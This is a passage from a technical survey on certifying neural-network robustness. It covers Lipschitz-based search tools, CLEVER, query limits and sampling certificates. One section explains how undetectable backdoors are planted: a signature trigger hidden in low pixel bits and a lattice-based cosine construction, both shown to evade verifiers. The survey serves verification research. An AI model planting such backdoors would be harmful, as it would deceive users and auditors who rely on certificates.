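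Margins vary from picture to picture, which can save queries. *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2021) studies how many queries it takes to find the maximum of a function with a known L and certify how close the answer is. Finding the worst margin is a problem of this kind. The paper proves that the number of queries is nearly proportional to the integral of 1/(g(x) + a)^d over the region, where g(x) is how far the function lies below its maximum at x and a is the required accuracy. For robustness, this means that pictures with comfortable margins need few queries, and most of the queries go to pictures whose margins are close to the worst. The extreme case is a flat function, where any single query finds the maximum but certifying it takes about (L/a)^d queries, because a bump could be hidden anywhere.

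The certifier also needs a value for L. Bachoc and colleagues assume a known bound and remark that the exact constant is rarely known for practical black-box problems. Queries can't supply a safe value, because the steepest slope between two queried pictures shows only that L is at least that large. Like the other measurements, this one misses a hidden spike.

### Certification with a query budget

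A certifier can assume that the classifier belongs to a known class of functions instead of limiting its slope. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) examines when this assumption is enough if the user can query the classifier only for labels. The classifier fails on a labelled input if it gives any input in the perturbation set a different label, and its robust loss is the probability of failure on an input from the user's data. The certifier receives a random sample of inputs and a query budget, and must estimate the robust loss to a chosen accuracy with a chosen confidence. A class is certifiable if a single procedure can do this for every classifier in the class and every data distribution, with a sample size and query budget that depend only on the accuracy and confidence.

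The result concerns a share of inputs, so a classifier with a certified robust loss of 3% may still fail on a particular image. Robustness on a single input is a special case, though, because the distribution can put all its weight on that input.

Their positive example is the class of half-planes, classifiers that label the two sides of a straight line differently. When the perturbation set is an ℓ1 ball, which is a diamond in the plane, any line that cuts part of the diamond off from its centre also cuts off at least one corner. Five queries, at the centre and the four corners, are therefore enough to determine the robust loss at each sampled input. By a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality), about 740 inputs and 3,700 queries give the overall robust loss to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence.

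If the diamond becomes a disc, the same class is no longer certifiable. A disc has no corners, so however many points the certifier queries, some line consistent with the answers cuts a sliver off the disc while another just misses it. Ashtiani and colleagues proved this for deterministic certifiers and left the question open for randomised ones.

Discs become certifiable again if the certifier is allowed a small margin γ in the radius. In this tolerant certification, it must reject classifiers that fail within radius 1 and accept those that are safe out to radius 1 + γ, but it may give either answer for classifiers in between. It can then query the corners of a regular polygon that fits between the two circles. If all the corners have the same label as the centre, the classifier's boundary line misses the polygon and therefore the inner disc. If any corner has a different label, the label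 changes within the outer disc. The polygon needs 8 corners for γ = 0.1, 23 for γ = 0.01 and 71 for γ = 0.001, so the number of corners grows only as 1/√γ.

Some simple classes cannot be certified with a finite number of queries, even with tolerance. One example is the class of classifiers that label one point of the plane 1 and every other point 0. The usual measure of a class's complexity is its VC dimension, the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way. This class has a VC dimension of 1, compared with 3 for half-planes. Certification still fails because, as in the spike argument, the special point may always be one that the certifier did not query.

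The certifiable cases all have a witness set, which is a fixed, finite list of points around each input. For every classifier in the class, the labels of these points are enough to determine whether the label changes anywhere in the perturbation set. Ashtiani and colleagues proved that a witness set exists whenever classifiers in the class can cut only finitely many smallest pieces out of the perturbation set. For half-planes and diamonds, those pieces are the four corners. For the single-point classifiers, there are infinitely many because every point is its own piece.

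A failed attack also counts as a proof of robustness when the points it tries form a witness set. This is true of any attack that always tries the same points around an input and, for a given class of models, always finds an adversarial example if one exists. Projected gradient descent has no such guarantee for neural networks.

Even a finite witness set can be too large to use. For linear classifiers on 784-pixel images, the ℓ1 ball has 1,568 corners, but the ℓ∞ cube has 2⁷⁸⁴, and a linear classifier can separate any one corner from the rest. If the classifier returns scores instead of labels, 785 well-chosen queries are enough to determine its linear function. Neural networks are not linear, and nobody has found a comparable shortcut for them in general.

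### One spare gate

Knowing the size of the network might help rule out a spike, since a spike needs extra neurons. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) show in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* that this advantage can be lost when the network is even slightly larger than it needs to be. They certify that a model computes exactly the intended function on every n-bit input, rather than that it is robust. A certificate is a set of labelled examples that only the intended function fits, among all the functions in a given class. Their lower bounds are on the size of the smallest such set, so they hold even if someone who knows the intended function picks the examples.

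One clear result concerns circuits of threshold gates, which output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a set value and 0 otherwise. Take any function that a circuit with s gates and at least two layers can compute, and let the class contain all circuits of the same depth with up to s + 1 gates. The spare gate can detect one particular input and change the output there. This gives 2ⁿ altered circuits, one for each n-bit input. Each example rules out only one of them, so the certificate must contain every possible input. Without the spare gate, some of the same functions have certificates whose size grows only polynomially with n.

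The construction also applies to robustness. If a circuit gives the same label to every input in a perturbation set, then for each of those inputs there is a circuit with one more gate whose output differs only on that input. A certifier would therefore have to query every input in the set, even if it were given the circuit's size to within one gate.

For transformers, adding one attention head in the last layer and six numbers per token has the same effect. The proof covers transformers with a simplified form of attention that averages the values at the highest-scoring positions instead of using a softmax.

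Allowing a few mistakes hardly helps. If the allowed number of wrong inputs grows only polynomially with n, the certificate is still exponentially large. If a fixed share of inputs may be wrong, a polynomial number of examples is enough, but 1% of all 100-bit inputs is about 10²⁸ inputs.

These bounds cover every function in the class, but training might produce only well-behaved ones. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave that question open, though their experiments give some reason for doubt. They trained 150 transformers for each of three number lengths to recognise correct binary sums, and checked each one on tens of thousands of pairs of numbers. Every model passed, but a larger test exposed errors that nobody had planted in 1 of the 8-bit models, 10 of the 10-bit models and 44 of the 12-bit models. The ten faulty 10-bit models all failed on different inputs. Ten well-chosen examples would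 have caught them all, but a random sample needed 3,010,601 of the roughly 3.1 million test examples for a 95% chance of doing so.

### Backdoors that queries cannot find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) show how a dishonest trainer can put an adversarial example next to every input and hide them all from anyone who can only query the network.

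The method relies on digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can attach to any message a signature, a string of bits that anyone can check but nobody else can feasibly forge. The trainer adds a signature check to an ordinary network, and the new network treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a signature. If the signature is valid, the new network returns whatever label the message specifies. Otherwise it returns the original network's label. To change the label of a picture, the key holder computes a signature and writes it into the picture. Signatures of 512 bits are common, and one would fit into the lowest bits of 512 pixels. This changes each pixel by at most 1/255, so the altered picture lies well inside the perturbation set with ε = 0.1.

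The theorem holds for every training procedure if secure signature schemes exist. No polynomial-time algorithm that only queries the network can distinguish the backdoored version from the original with more than a negligible advantage. Seeing some doctored inputs also doesn't help anyone make new ones.

Suppose the original network is perfectly robust. An efficient black-box certifier will issue practically the same certificates for the backdoored version, and all of them will be false. The backdoor is worse than the spike, which has to avoid a particular certifier's queries, because it defeats all efficient certifiers at once, including those that choose queries at random.

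Someone with access to the weights may recognise the signature check in the computation graph, because Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it there. Finding an input that triggers the check would still require forging a signature. A sound white-box verifier would not certify such a network, even if it could never find a counterexample.

Their second construction withstands full access. It applies to networks with one hidden layer of cosines, which return the sign of

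w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + w_m cos(2π(g_m·x + b_m)).

An honest trainer draws the vectors g_i at random from a normal distribution and then fits the output weights w_i to the data. A dishonest trainer chooses a secret vector k and draws each g_i from a slightly different distribution, in which g_i·k is almost exactly half an odd number, such as 1/2 or 3/2. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by an odd number of half-turns, which reverses the sign of each cosine and of their sum, so the label flips. Everything else in the training can be honest. Telling the two distributions apart is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. Under that assumption, no efficient algorithm can detect the backdoor, even with all the weights and the training data.

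The theorem also limits white-box verifiers. Suppose a sound verifier ran in polynomial time and certified a substantial fraction of the honest networks, for perturbation sets large enough to contain the change k. It could never certify a backdoored network, because that certificate would be false. Its verdicts would therefore distinguish backdoored networks from honest ones, which the theorem rules out. Goldwasser and colleagues call undetectable backdoors "a significant theoretical roadblock to certifying adversarial robustness".

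This obstacle may matter little for this family. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that people without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides. The honest networks are therefore probably fragile at that distance too, and a verifier would be right not to certify them.

### What only the weights can settle

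Both kinds of certifier thus face limits on what they can compute in a reasonable time. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) classifies the verification of ReLU networks over a box of inputs as co-NP-complete, the counterpart of the NP-completeness mentioned earlier. An adversarial example is a short proof that a network is not robust, but no equally short proof of robustness is known to exist in general. Given unlimited time, a complete verifier with access to the weights can still decide every case, but a certifier limited to finitely many queries to an arbitrary network cannot, because the answers don't contain enough information.

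Wurm also shows that detecting a backdoor trigger, one change that works across many inputs, can be harder than certifying robustness. A polynomial number of robustness checks cannot determine in general whether a trigger exists, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. This is a worst-case result, whereas Goldwasser and colleagues prove that particular planted backdoors are hard to find, and neither result implies the other. A sound certificate for one input excludes every adversarial example in the perturbation set, planted or not, so certifying that input doesn't require finding the trigger.

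The signature backdoor shows a more practical advantage of access to the weights, which can reveal a mechanism that no efficient use of queries would detect.

### Three ways out

The original goal was to prove, for an arbitrary network, that every input in the perturbation set gets the same label. A query-based certifier can still issue useful certificates if it gives up one part of that goal.

A black-box method can assume something about the function instead of allowing for an arbitrary network, as methods based on a Lipschitz constant L do. The certificate is then only as reliable as the assumption. Some networks have a limit on L built into their design, and Brau and colleagues note that these can return a certified radius without a separate verifier. But someone with only query access has to trust the designer about that limit. In a backdoored network, the margin changes sharply between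 a picture and its doctored copy, so any L small enough to certify the picture would be wrong.

Methods based on random sampling certify that almost every input in the perturbation set keeps its label, rather than every input. This rules out wide regions of failure, but narrow spikes and inputs with a valid signature can make up such a tiny share of the set that the certificate is true even though someone who knows where to look can easily fool the network.

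The remaining option is to certify a modified classifier, as randomized smoothing does by voting over noisy copies of the input. A certifier that controls the modification can limit how sharply the new output changes, whatever the original network does, so it can neutralize a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that averaging a network's output over random input changes of a chosen size σ removes adversarial examples at distances well below σ, even if the network is malicious. Keeping the averaged version accurate also requires assuming that the true labels and the input distribution are smooth enough. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, 2024) describes other ways to remove backdoors without detecting them, again with black-box access and assumptions about the true labels.

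Averaging protects against a backdoor only if its scale, σ, is large enough to cover the changes the backdoor uses. A trainer who knows σ in advance can design a backdoor that uses larger changes, and raising σ to cover them makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs.

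## Certificates that assume a limit on how fast the output changes

A certifier that knows a Lipschitz constant L for the margin can use the result of each query to work out where the margin could still be low and query there next, rather than spreading its queries evenly over the perturbation set. This method, called Lipschitz optimisation, goes back to work by Piyavskii and Shubert in 1972.

### Querying the lowest possible point

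Suppose only one pixel may change, and its value x can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The margin is 1.0 when x is 0 and 0.6 when x is 1, and L is 2. The margin at 0 implies that the margin at x is at least 1.0 − 2x, and the margin at 1 implies that it is at least 0.6 − 2(1 − x). These two lines cross at x = 0.6, at a height of −0.2, so the margin is at least −0.2 everywhere, which is too low for a certificate.

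In general, if the margins at two neighbouring queries a and b are m_a and m_b, the lowest the margin can be between them is

(m_a + m_b)/2 − L(b − a)/2,

and the lines cross at

(a + b)/2 + (m_a − m_b)/(2L).

The next query goes to the crossing. If the network returns a margin of 0.7 at x = 0.6, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.25 on both sides, so three queries have certified the whole range. If a query at the midpoint had also returned 0.7, the bound would have been only 0.15. With more pairs of neighbours, the search always picks the pair with the lowest crossing. The margin at that crossing is a lower bound on the minimum, and the smallest margin found so far, here 0.6, is an upper bound. The search stops when the two bounds are close enough.

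The certificate depends on L. If the true constant is 4, the same three answers prove only that the margin is at least −0.35, so the certificate is void. The answers don't reveal this, because the steepest slope between any two of them is 0.5.

### Several pixels at once

Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, built a certifier called DeepGO on this search. It accepts sigmoid, max pooling and softmax layers, which many exact solvers of the time couldn't handle. To vary several pixels, DeepGO nests the searches. The outer search varies the first pixel, and at each point it runs a complete search over the second pixel, which runs searches over the third in the same way. If each search takes 10 steps, two pixels need 100 queries and eight need 100 million. DeepGO can save some queries by moving between the searches adaptively,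 but the number still grows exponentially with the number of pixels in the worst case. The size of the network affects only the time per query.

A comparison on small networks with two inputs shows this. The task was to find the range of the output to within 0.01, and SHERLOCK is a solver-based tool that does the same.

| Network | DeepGO | SHERLOCK | Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 100 neurons | 0.4 s | 1.9 s | 115 s |
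| 1 layer, 1,000 neurons | 1.8 s | 478 s | Timed out |
| 6 layers, 250 neurons | 15.1 s | 588 s | Timed out |

Ruan and colleagues took the other tools' times from an earlier paper that used a more powerful machine than their laptop, so the hardware gave DeepGO no advantage. But the comparison used only two inputs, which is the best case for this kind of search. Ruan and colleagues also tested digit networks with up to 19 layers, letting eight chosen pixels of a 14×14 picture take any brightness while keeping the other 188 fixed. For one picture of a 0, DeepGO found that the network's confidence, initially 99.95%, could not fall below 74.36%, so no change to those eight pixels could change the label.

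DeepGO gets the limit L either from the network's weights or from slopes observed during the search. DeepAgn (Zhang et al., 2023) uses observed slopes, so it needs only the network's confidence values.

### What DeepAgn measured

Zhang and colleagues first prove that recurrent networks have a Lipschitz constant when their inputs are bounded. Each layer of the unrolled network has a constant, so the whole network has one too. The same search can therefore run on feedforward networks, recurrent networks and mixtures of the two. But the search needs the constant's value, and the proof shows only that the constant exists.

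The main comparison is with POPQORN, the white-box verifier for recurrent networks, on MNIST digits that each network receives in pieces. These are average safe radii for networks with 64 hidden units:

| Network | DeepAgn radius | DeepAgn time | POPQORN radius | POPQORN time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 4 steps | 0.134 | 254 s | 0.033 | 1.3 s |
| Plain, 14 steps | 0.325 | 228 s | 0.234 | 11.7 s |
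| Plain, 56 steps | 0.437 | 314 s | No result | No result |
| LSTM, 4 steps | 0.320 | 251 s | 0.0004 | 308 s |
| LSTM, 56 steps | 0.634 | 492 s | 0.031 | 557 s |

DeepAgn unrolls the network, but its running time depends much less on sequence length than one would expect from such a method. It also returned a radius where POPQORN returned none. The radii are harder to interpret because the results don't include the number of pixels that were free to change, which probably differed between the tools. On a plain network with 4 steps and 32 units, DeepAgn's average safe radius was 0.62. When POPQORN's developers attacked a network of the same design, they needed an average change of only 0.26 per pixel. Unless the two networks were very different, 0.62 can't be a safe radius for changes to the whole picture. DeepAgn more likely varied a few pixels, since Zhang and colleagues report that its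 running time grows exponentially with the number of pixels varied.

The two case studies do state how many inputs changed. The first tests a deep convolutional network that sorts one-second recordings into 35 classes. DeepAgn varied 7 of the 8,000 values in a recording and gave 0.1591 as the exact maximum safe radius, but the same experiment also lists the network as safe at 0.2, which contradicts that figure. The second tests a network of convolutional and LSTM layers that reads words from scanned documents. DeepAgn varied six pixels and found the smallest change that altered a letter. For one word, that change was 0.0631 and turned an R into a B. Premise 4 holds here in practice, because a query-based tool ran immediately on a network that, as far as Zhang and colleagues knew, no other verifier could handle, though the certificate covers changes to only six pixels.

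### An estimated constant

DeepAgn sets the Lipschitz constant L to the steepest slope measured between neighbouring queries, multiplied by a factor η greater than 1. In one test, Zhang and colleagues fixed L by hand instead. A value of 0.1 produced a false safe radius, while values of 1 or more produced the correct one, though larger values required more queries. They could identify the false radius because they already knew the correct one, which a user who needs the certificate would not know.

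The argument for the estimate is that, as the queries fill the range, the steepest observed slope approaches the true one, so multiplying by η lifts the estimate above it. But a real search stops after finitely many queries, when its two bounds are close, and those bounds already depend on the estimate. With the earlier margins of 1.0 and 0.6 and η = 1.5, the observed slope is 0.4, so the estimate of L is 0.6 and the lower bound is 0.5. The upper bound is 0.6. With a tolerance of 0.1, the search would stop there and certify the range without querying any point inside it.

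Even an unlimited search may not help, because its queries may leave part of the range unexplored. Suppose the margin falls in a straight line from 1.0 at x = 0 to 0.6 at x = 1, apart from a narrow dip below zero around x = 0.25. The search queries x = 0.83 and x = 0.69. The margin is on the straight line at both points, so the search keeps its estimate of 0.6 for the maximum slope. Its lower bound on the margin to the left of 0.83 is now 0.65, which is above the margin of 0.6 already found at x = 1. All its later queries therefore fall between 0.83 and 1, and it never finds the dip.

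With a valid L, the search could safely skip the left side, because the bound there would be true. The convergence proof therefore holds for a known constant but not for an estimated one. DeepAgn's radii are good evidence of robustness when few inputs vary and the margin changes smoothly. They are not sound certificates for an arbitrary network, although the search is often described as having provable guarantees.

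### A few parameters that move every pixel

Searching only a few dimensions is less restrictive when each dimension changes the whole image. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to rotation, scaling and shifts. Rotating an image by a few degrees can change thousands of pixels by large amounts, far outside any small ℓ∞ set, yet one number describes the rotation. Rotation, scaling, horizontal shift and vertical shift together need four numbers, whatever the size of the image.

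Their tool, GeoRobust, uses a search method from 1993 called DIRECT, which doesn't need L to choose its queries. It divides the range of parameters into boxes and queries the centre of each. For any assumed L, the most promising box is the one with the lowest value of

margin at the centre − L × size of the box.

As L increases, the most promising boxes shift from those whose centres already have low margins to big boxes that the search has hardly explored. DIRECT divides every box that would be the most promising for some L. GeoRobust also divides some of the next most promising boxes, because a graphics processor can evaluate many images in one batch.

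Each round divides at least one of the largest boxes, so an unlimited search does fill the range, and the dip in the earlier example would eventually turn up. Wang and colleagues prove that with n parameters, the lowest margin found after T rounds exceeds the true minimum by less than

L/(T + 1)^(1/n),

where L is now the most the margin can change per full range of a parameter. After 150 rounds, the limit in their ImageNet tests, this is L/151 for one parameter but about 0.29L for four. The user still needs L to turn either into a number.

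GeoRobust instead estimates a lower bound. It finds the box with the lowest margin at its centre, then subtracts from that margin the steepest observed slope times the distance from the centre to a corner. If the result is positive, it counts the picture as verified. That conclusion is correct if the slope is not an underestimate and the box contains the true minimum, but the search establishes neither. Ruling out a failure in the other boxes would require a bound for them too.

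In five single-parameter tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, GeoRobust verified exactly the share of pictures that survived a grid search of 2,000 queries, using 244 queries on average. For CIFAR-10 pictures rotated by up to 30 degrees, that share was 66.4%. TSS, a method based on randomized smoothing, certified 63.6%, but its guarantee is stronger. A grid search can miss failures, and GeoRobust may have missed the same ones.

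GeoRobust verified 46% of pictures on ResNet50, an ImageNet classifier, with all four parameters free, using about 1,300 queries and 4.5 seconds per picture. The grid search also verified 46%, but used 100,000 queries and 251 seconds per picture. Wang and colleagues then tested 18 ImageNet classifiers against rotations of up to 20 degrees, scaling by up to 10% and shifts of up to 22.4 pixels. Results for five of them are below.

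| Classifier | Parameters | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Verified | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 (convolutional) | 22 million | 64.4% | 10.6% | 9.0% | 3.1 s |
| ResNet101 (convolutional) | 45 million | 80.0% | 54.2% | 48.2% | 5.8 s |
| Swin (transformer) | 88 million | 80.2% | 34.6% | 13.2% | 5.4 s |
| Large ViT (transformer) | 300 million | 83.4% | 49.2% | 40.2% | 10.4 s |
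| Large BEiT (transformer) | 230 million | 85.6% | 65.6% | 58.2% | 10.5 s |

This is the strongest practical case for querying so far. The same program handled convolutional networks, transformers and two designs that use neither convolution nor attention, while the vision transformers used to test pixel robustness in VNN-COMP 2025 had at most 76,000 parameters. However, the perturbation sets are not comparable, because GeoRobust searches over four numbers and a white-box verifier has to account for thousands of independent pixels. GeoRobust also left many cases undecided. For Swin, 21% of the pictures withstood the attack but had no positive bound.

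### Estimating the constant from gradients

CLEVER, introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), focuses on estimating L. It uses the fact that a smooth function's smallest Lipschitz constant over a ball is the length of the longest gradient in it. CLEVER computes the gradient of the margin at 1,024 random points around the picture, keeps the greatest length, and repeats this 500 times. According to extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, the largest values in big samples can follow only three families of distributions, and one of these, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper end. CLEVER fits that distribution to the 500 maxima and takes its upper end as the estimate of L. The score is the margin at the picture divided by this estimate.

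CLEVER gets its gradients from backpropagation, which runs backwards through the network's operators, so it needs the weights even though it has no bounding rules. It worked on ImageNet networks in 2018, when verifiers were limited to small ones. For ResNet-50 and a randomly chosen wrong class, the average score was 0.299 in ℓ2 distance, while the adversarial examples found by an attack were 0.647 away on average. For Inception-v3, another ImageNet classifier, the averages were 0.466 and 0.595, but on 23% of the pictures the score was larger than the distance to an adversarial example the attack had found, so it would have been a false certificate.

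Weng and colleagues also tried an older method that needs only outputs and estimates L from the slopes between pairs of random points, but it did much worse. On one digit network, with the runner-up as the target class, it gave a safe ℓ∞ radius of 0.826, although an attack succeeded at 0.211. A random direction in 784 dimensions is almost perpendicular to the steepest one, so the slope along it is typically about 1/28 of the steepest slope. This problem affects DeepAgn and GeoRobust less because they search only a few dimensions, which is another reason not to expect their estimates to work for whole pictures.

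Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and gave a counterexample in which a staircase function, placed in front of a fragile network, rounds every pixel to one of 255 levels. The pictures look the same, and the network is about as easy to fool as before. But the staircase is flat almost everywhere, so every gradient that CLEVER samples is zero, and the network gets a score that indicates high robustness. A staircase has no Lipschitz constant, so it violates CLEVER's assumptions, but replacing its jumps with short, steep ramps gives it one. The ramps can be made narrow enough that the chance of sampling one is as small as desired. Goodfellow adds that rounding inside a computer can flatten gradients by accident, and CLEVER has no way to detect this.

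Six months later, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) replied that CLEVER is a white-box tool for designers, who know that the staircase is there. They can run the picture through the staircase as usual but compute gradients as if it returned its input unchanged. The researchers tried this on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier, with two kinds of preprocessing that hide gradients. For random target classes, the average score was 0.356 without preprocessing, 0.262 with each colour reduced to 3 bits, and 0.278 with JPEG compression, so the hidden gradients no longer inflated the score.

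That disposes of the staircase for someone who can see it. For someone who can't, the reply concedes the point, since Weng and colleagues agree that estimating gradients from outputs would fail on such a network. It also leaves the general objection standing. Their other extension replaces the limit on slope with a limit on curvature. If the gradient at the picture has length b, the margin there is m, and the curvature never exceeds a, the label is safe within

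(√(b² + 2am) − b)/a.

With m = 0.6, b = 1 and a = 4, the formula gives 0.35. The formula is proven, but CLEVER again estimates the value of a by sampling, so the result is still an estimate.

### Where a trustworthy constant can come from

Someone with the weights can calculate a valid L using simple rules, which Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) collect and prove in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. A ReLU has constant 1. Constants multiply when one function feeds another and add when two functions are added. For example, if the layers bypassed by a skip connection have constant 3, the whole residual block has a constant of at most 4, because the skip connection itself has constant 1.

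These rules lose precision even on the two-pixel network from the white-box section. There s = 2p − 3q + 0.5, so changing each pixel by at most δ changes s by at most 5δ. Each of the two ReLUs passes on at most 5δ, so the rules give a bound of 10 on L for their difference. The margin at the original picture is 0.6, so the certified ℓ∞ radius is 0.06. The bound of 10 allows for one ReLU rising while the other falls, but both rise and fall with s, so their difference changes by at most 5δ. The smallest valid constant is therefore 5, which doubles the radius to 0.12. Even this radius understates the network's robustness, because its label never changes. The loss of precision compounds in deep networks, where 20 layers with a constant of 2 each give a product of about a million.

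Finding the smallest valid constant is NP-hard, as Wang and colleagues note. The methods that Luo and colleagues review for tightening the constant include propagating bounds on the derivatives through the layers and solving relaxed optimisation problems. These methods need the computation graph and a rule for each operator, so they are white-box verifiers too, and the requirement in premise 1 still applies.

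The rules can also be wrong. Luo and colleagues correct the published constants of two common functions, from 1 to 1/4 for the sigmoid and from 1 to 1/2 for softmax. Those mistakes were harmless, because too large a constant only shrinks the certificate. The softmax formula in the DeepGO paper can give too small a constant, which makes the certificate too large. It uses the softmax's input scores where the derivative has its output probabilities. With two classes and both scores near 0, the formula gives a constant near 0, although a small increase in one score raises its probability by about a quarter of that increase.

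A designer can avoid the loose product by giving every layer a constant of 1, which keeps the whole network's constant at or below 1. For a linear layer, this means the matrix never stretches an input. Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways to do this. Training can penalise matrices that stretch inputs, which brings the constant close to 1 but doesn't guarantee it. The layer can compute its matrix from freely adjustable numbers, using a formula whose result never stretches an input. Or the training algorithm can move only among matrices that preserve length. LipNeXt, a 2026 design that uses the third method, extends the approach to networks with a billion parameters.

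If a network's vector of scores changes by at most L times the ℓ2 change in the input, the gap between any two scores changes by at most √2 L times the input change. The worst case is one score falling while the other rises equally. The certified ℓ2 radius is therefore the margin, meaning the gap between the top two scores, divided by √2 L. Once L is known, computing this radius takes one run of the network. Networks built to have a known L also need training that rewards large margins, since a tiny margin yields a valid but useless radius. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network classified a CIFAR-10 picture with a margin of 10.2 but lost all of it within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with a built-in L certified a radius of 0.24.

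Certifying larger radii lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, and more training data helps only slowly. On CIFAR-10, doubling the data adds about 5% to certified robust accuracy. Architecture is a harder limit. Attention multiplies inputs by each other, so its slope grows with the size of the inputs and no constant bounds it for all inputs. Such a constant exists for pictures with bounded pixels, but it may be very large. Designers have replaced the inner product with a squared distance and replaced layer normalisation, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Building the constant in therefore moves the work of premise 3 from the verifier to the design of the network.

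Implementation errors can also make these certificates wrong. The power method, the standard way to compute how far a matrix can stretch an input, approaches the answer from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and every radius too large. Gram iteration, a newer method, approaches from above, so stopping it early makes the radii too small instead, which is safe. Tobler and colleagues, whose work Brau and colleagues describe, checked a certifier of this kind with formal proofs and found exploitable faults in the reference code of GloRo, a well-known method. In one demonstration, a model was certified on 98.42% of MNIST test pictures at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance.

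If a designer publishes the constant but keeps the weights secret, users can disprove it by finding two inputs between which the scores change faster than the constant allows. They can't confirm it through queries, so someone who has the weights would have to check it.

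## Certificates from random sampling

Random sampling needs neither a Lipschitz constant nor bounding rules. The certifier draws inputs at random from the perturbation set, queries the network at each one, and issues a certificate if the label never changes. The guarantee covers almost every input in the set instead of all of them.

### Coverage and confidence

Such a guarantee contains two probabilities. Coverage is the probability that a new input, drawn in the same way, keeps its label. If each pixel moves independently by a uniformly random amount between −ε and ε, coverage is the fraction of the perturbation set's volume on which the label stays the same. Because the certifier tests only a sample, it can miss fairly common failures by chance. Confidence is the probability, over the draw of the sample, that it doesn't. At 99.9% coverage and 99.9% confidence, a network whose label changes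 on more than 0.1% of draws has at most a 0.1% chance of getting a certificate.

The sample size follows from a short calculation. If the true coverage is R, then n independent draws all keep their label with probability Rⁿ. For a confidence of C, this must be at most 1 − C, so

n ≥ ln(1 − C)/ln R.

With R = C = 0.999, that means 6,905 samples. If the certifier tolerates one failure in the sample, a bad network has more ways to pass, and the condition becomes

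Rⁿ + n(1 − R)Rⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1 − C.

The smallest n that satisfies it is 9,230, the figure that Tumlin and colleagues report for NNV3.

| Coverage | Confidence | Samples needed, no failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.9% | 688 |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 6,905 |
| 99.9% | 99.9999% | 13,809 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 69,075 |
| 99.9999% | 99.9% | 6,907,752 |

Cutting the risk of a misleading sample by a factor of 1,000 only doubles the number of queries, whereas cutting the permitted share of failures by the same factor takes 1,000 times as many. The formula doesn't depend on the architecture or the number of inputs, so a digit classifier and a billion-parameter transformer need the same number of samples, although each query to the transformer takes longer. By comparison, a method that uses a known Lipschitz constant to cover the perturbation set of a 784-pixel image can take 2⁷⁸⁴ queries.

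The confidence applies to one certificate at a time. If a user tests 10,000 pictures and the coverage of each is slightly too low, about ten will pass by chance.

### What random draws miss

The guarantee applies to inputs drawn from the sampling distribution, but an attacker chooses the input. In the digit example, the perturbation set contains 10¹¹⁰⁰ pictures, so 0.1% of it is 10¹⁰⁹⁷ pictures, which may include every adversarial example.

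Random sampling can also miss failures that aren't confined to a narrow spike. Consider a classifier whose margin is a linear function of d pixels, with weights that all have the same size a. Moving every pixel by ε in the harmful direction lowers the margin by daε. If the margin at the original picture is daε/2, an attacker needs only half of the permitted change. The effects of random pixel changes on the margin mostly cancel out, and they do so more completely as d grows.

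| Inputs | Chance that one uniform draw changes the label |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% |
| 30 | Less than 1 in a million |
| 784 | Less than 10⁻⁴² |

With five inputs, 6,905 random draws would find about 175 failures. With 784 inputs, no feasible number of draws would find one, so the image is certified even though a single gradient is enough to attack it. The certificate is correct, because the coverage is far above 99.9%, but it has no bearing on whether an attack would succeed.

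### The conformal mode of NNV3

The certifier described so far records only whether each draw keeps its label. Conformal inference extends the same reasoning to numerical measurements. The certifier draws m inputs, computes a number for each, and uses one of the largest as a threshold. If it uses the second-largest, the formula for one failure gives the confidence that at least a share R of new draws will fall at or below the threshold. The numbers may have any distribution, as long as new inputs come from the same distribution as the sample. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) uses the beta distribution to give the general formula for the ℓ-th smallest of m numbers.

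NNV3 uses this method to bound all of a network's outputs together:

1. Draw training inputs from the perturbation set and record the network's outputs.
2. Train a small ReLU network, the surrogate, to imitate those outputs.
3. Use star sets to enclose every output that the surrogate can produce on the perturbation set.
4. Draw fresh inputs, the calibration set, and measure the gap between the surrogate's output and the network's output on each.
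5. Turn the sorted gaps into an error bound.
6. Enlarge the surrogate's set of outputs by the error bound and check the result against the property.

Suppose the surrogate's margin is at least 0.5 on the whole perturbation set and the error bound is 0.2. Then, with 99.9% confidence, the original network's margin is at least 0.3 on 99.9% of draws. Step 3 is a sound white-box proof about the surrogate, which contains only operators that the verifier already supports. The original network may contain attention or any other operator, because NNV3 only queries it. A poor surrogate makes the error bound larger and the property harder to prove, but the certificate remains valid.

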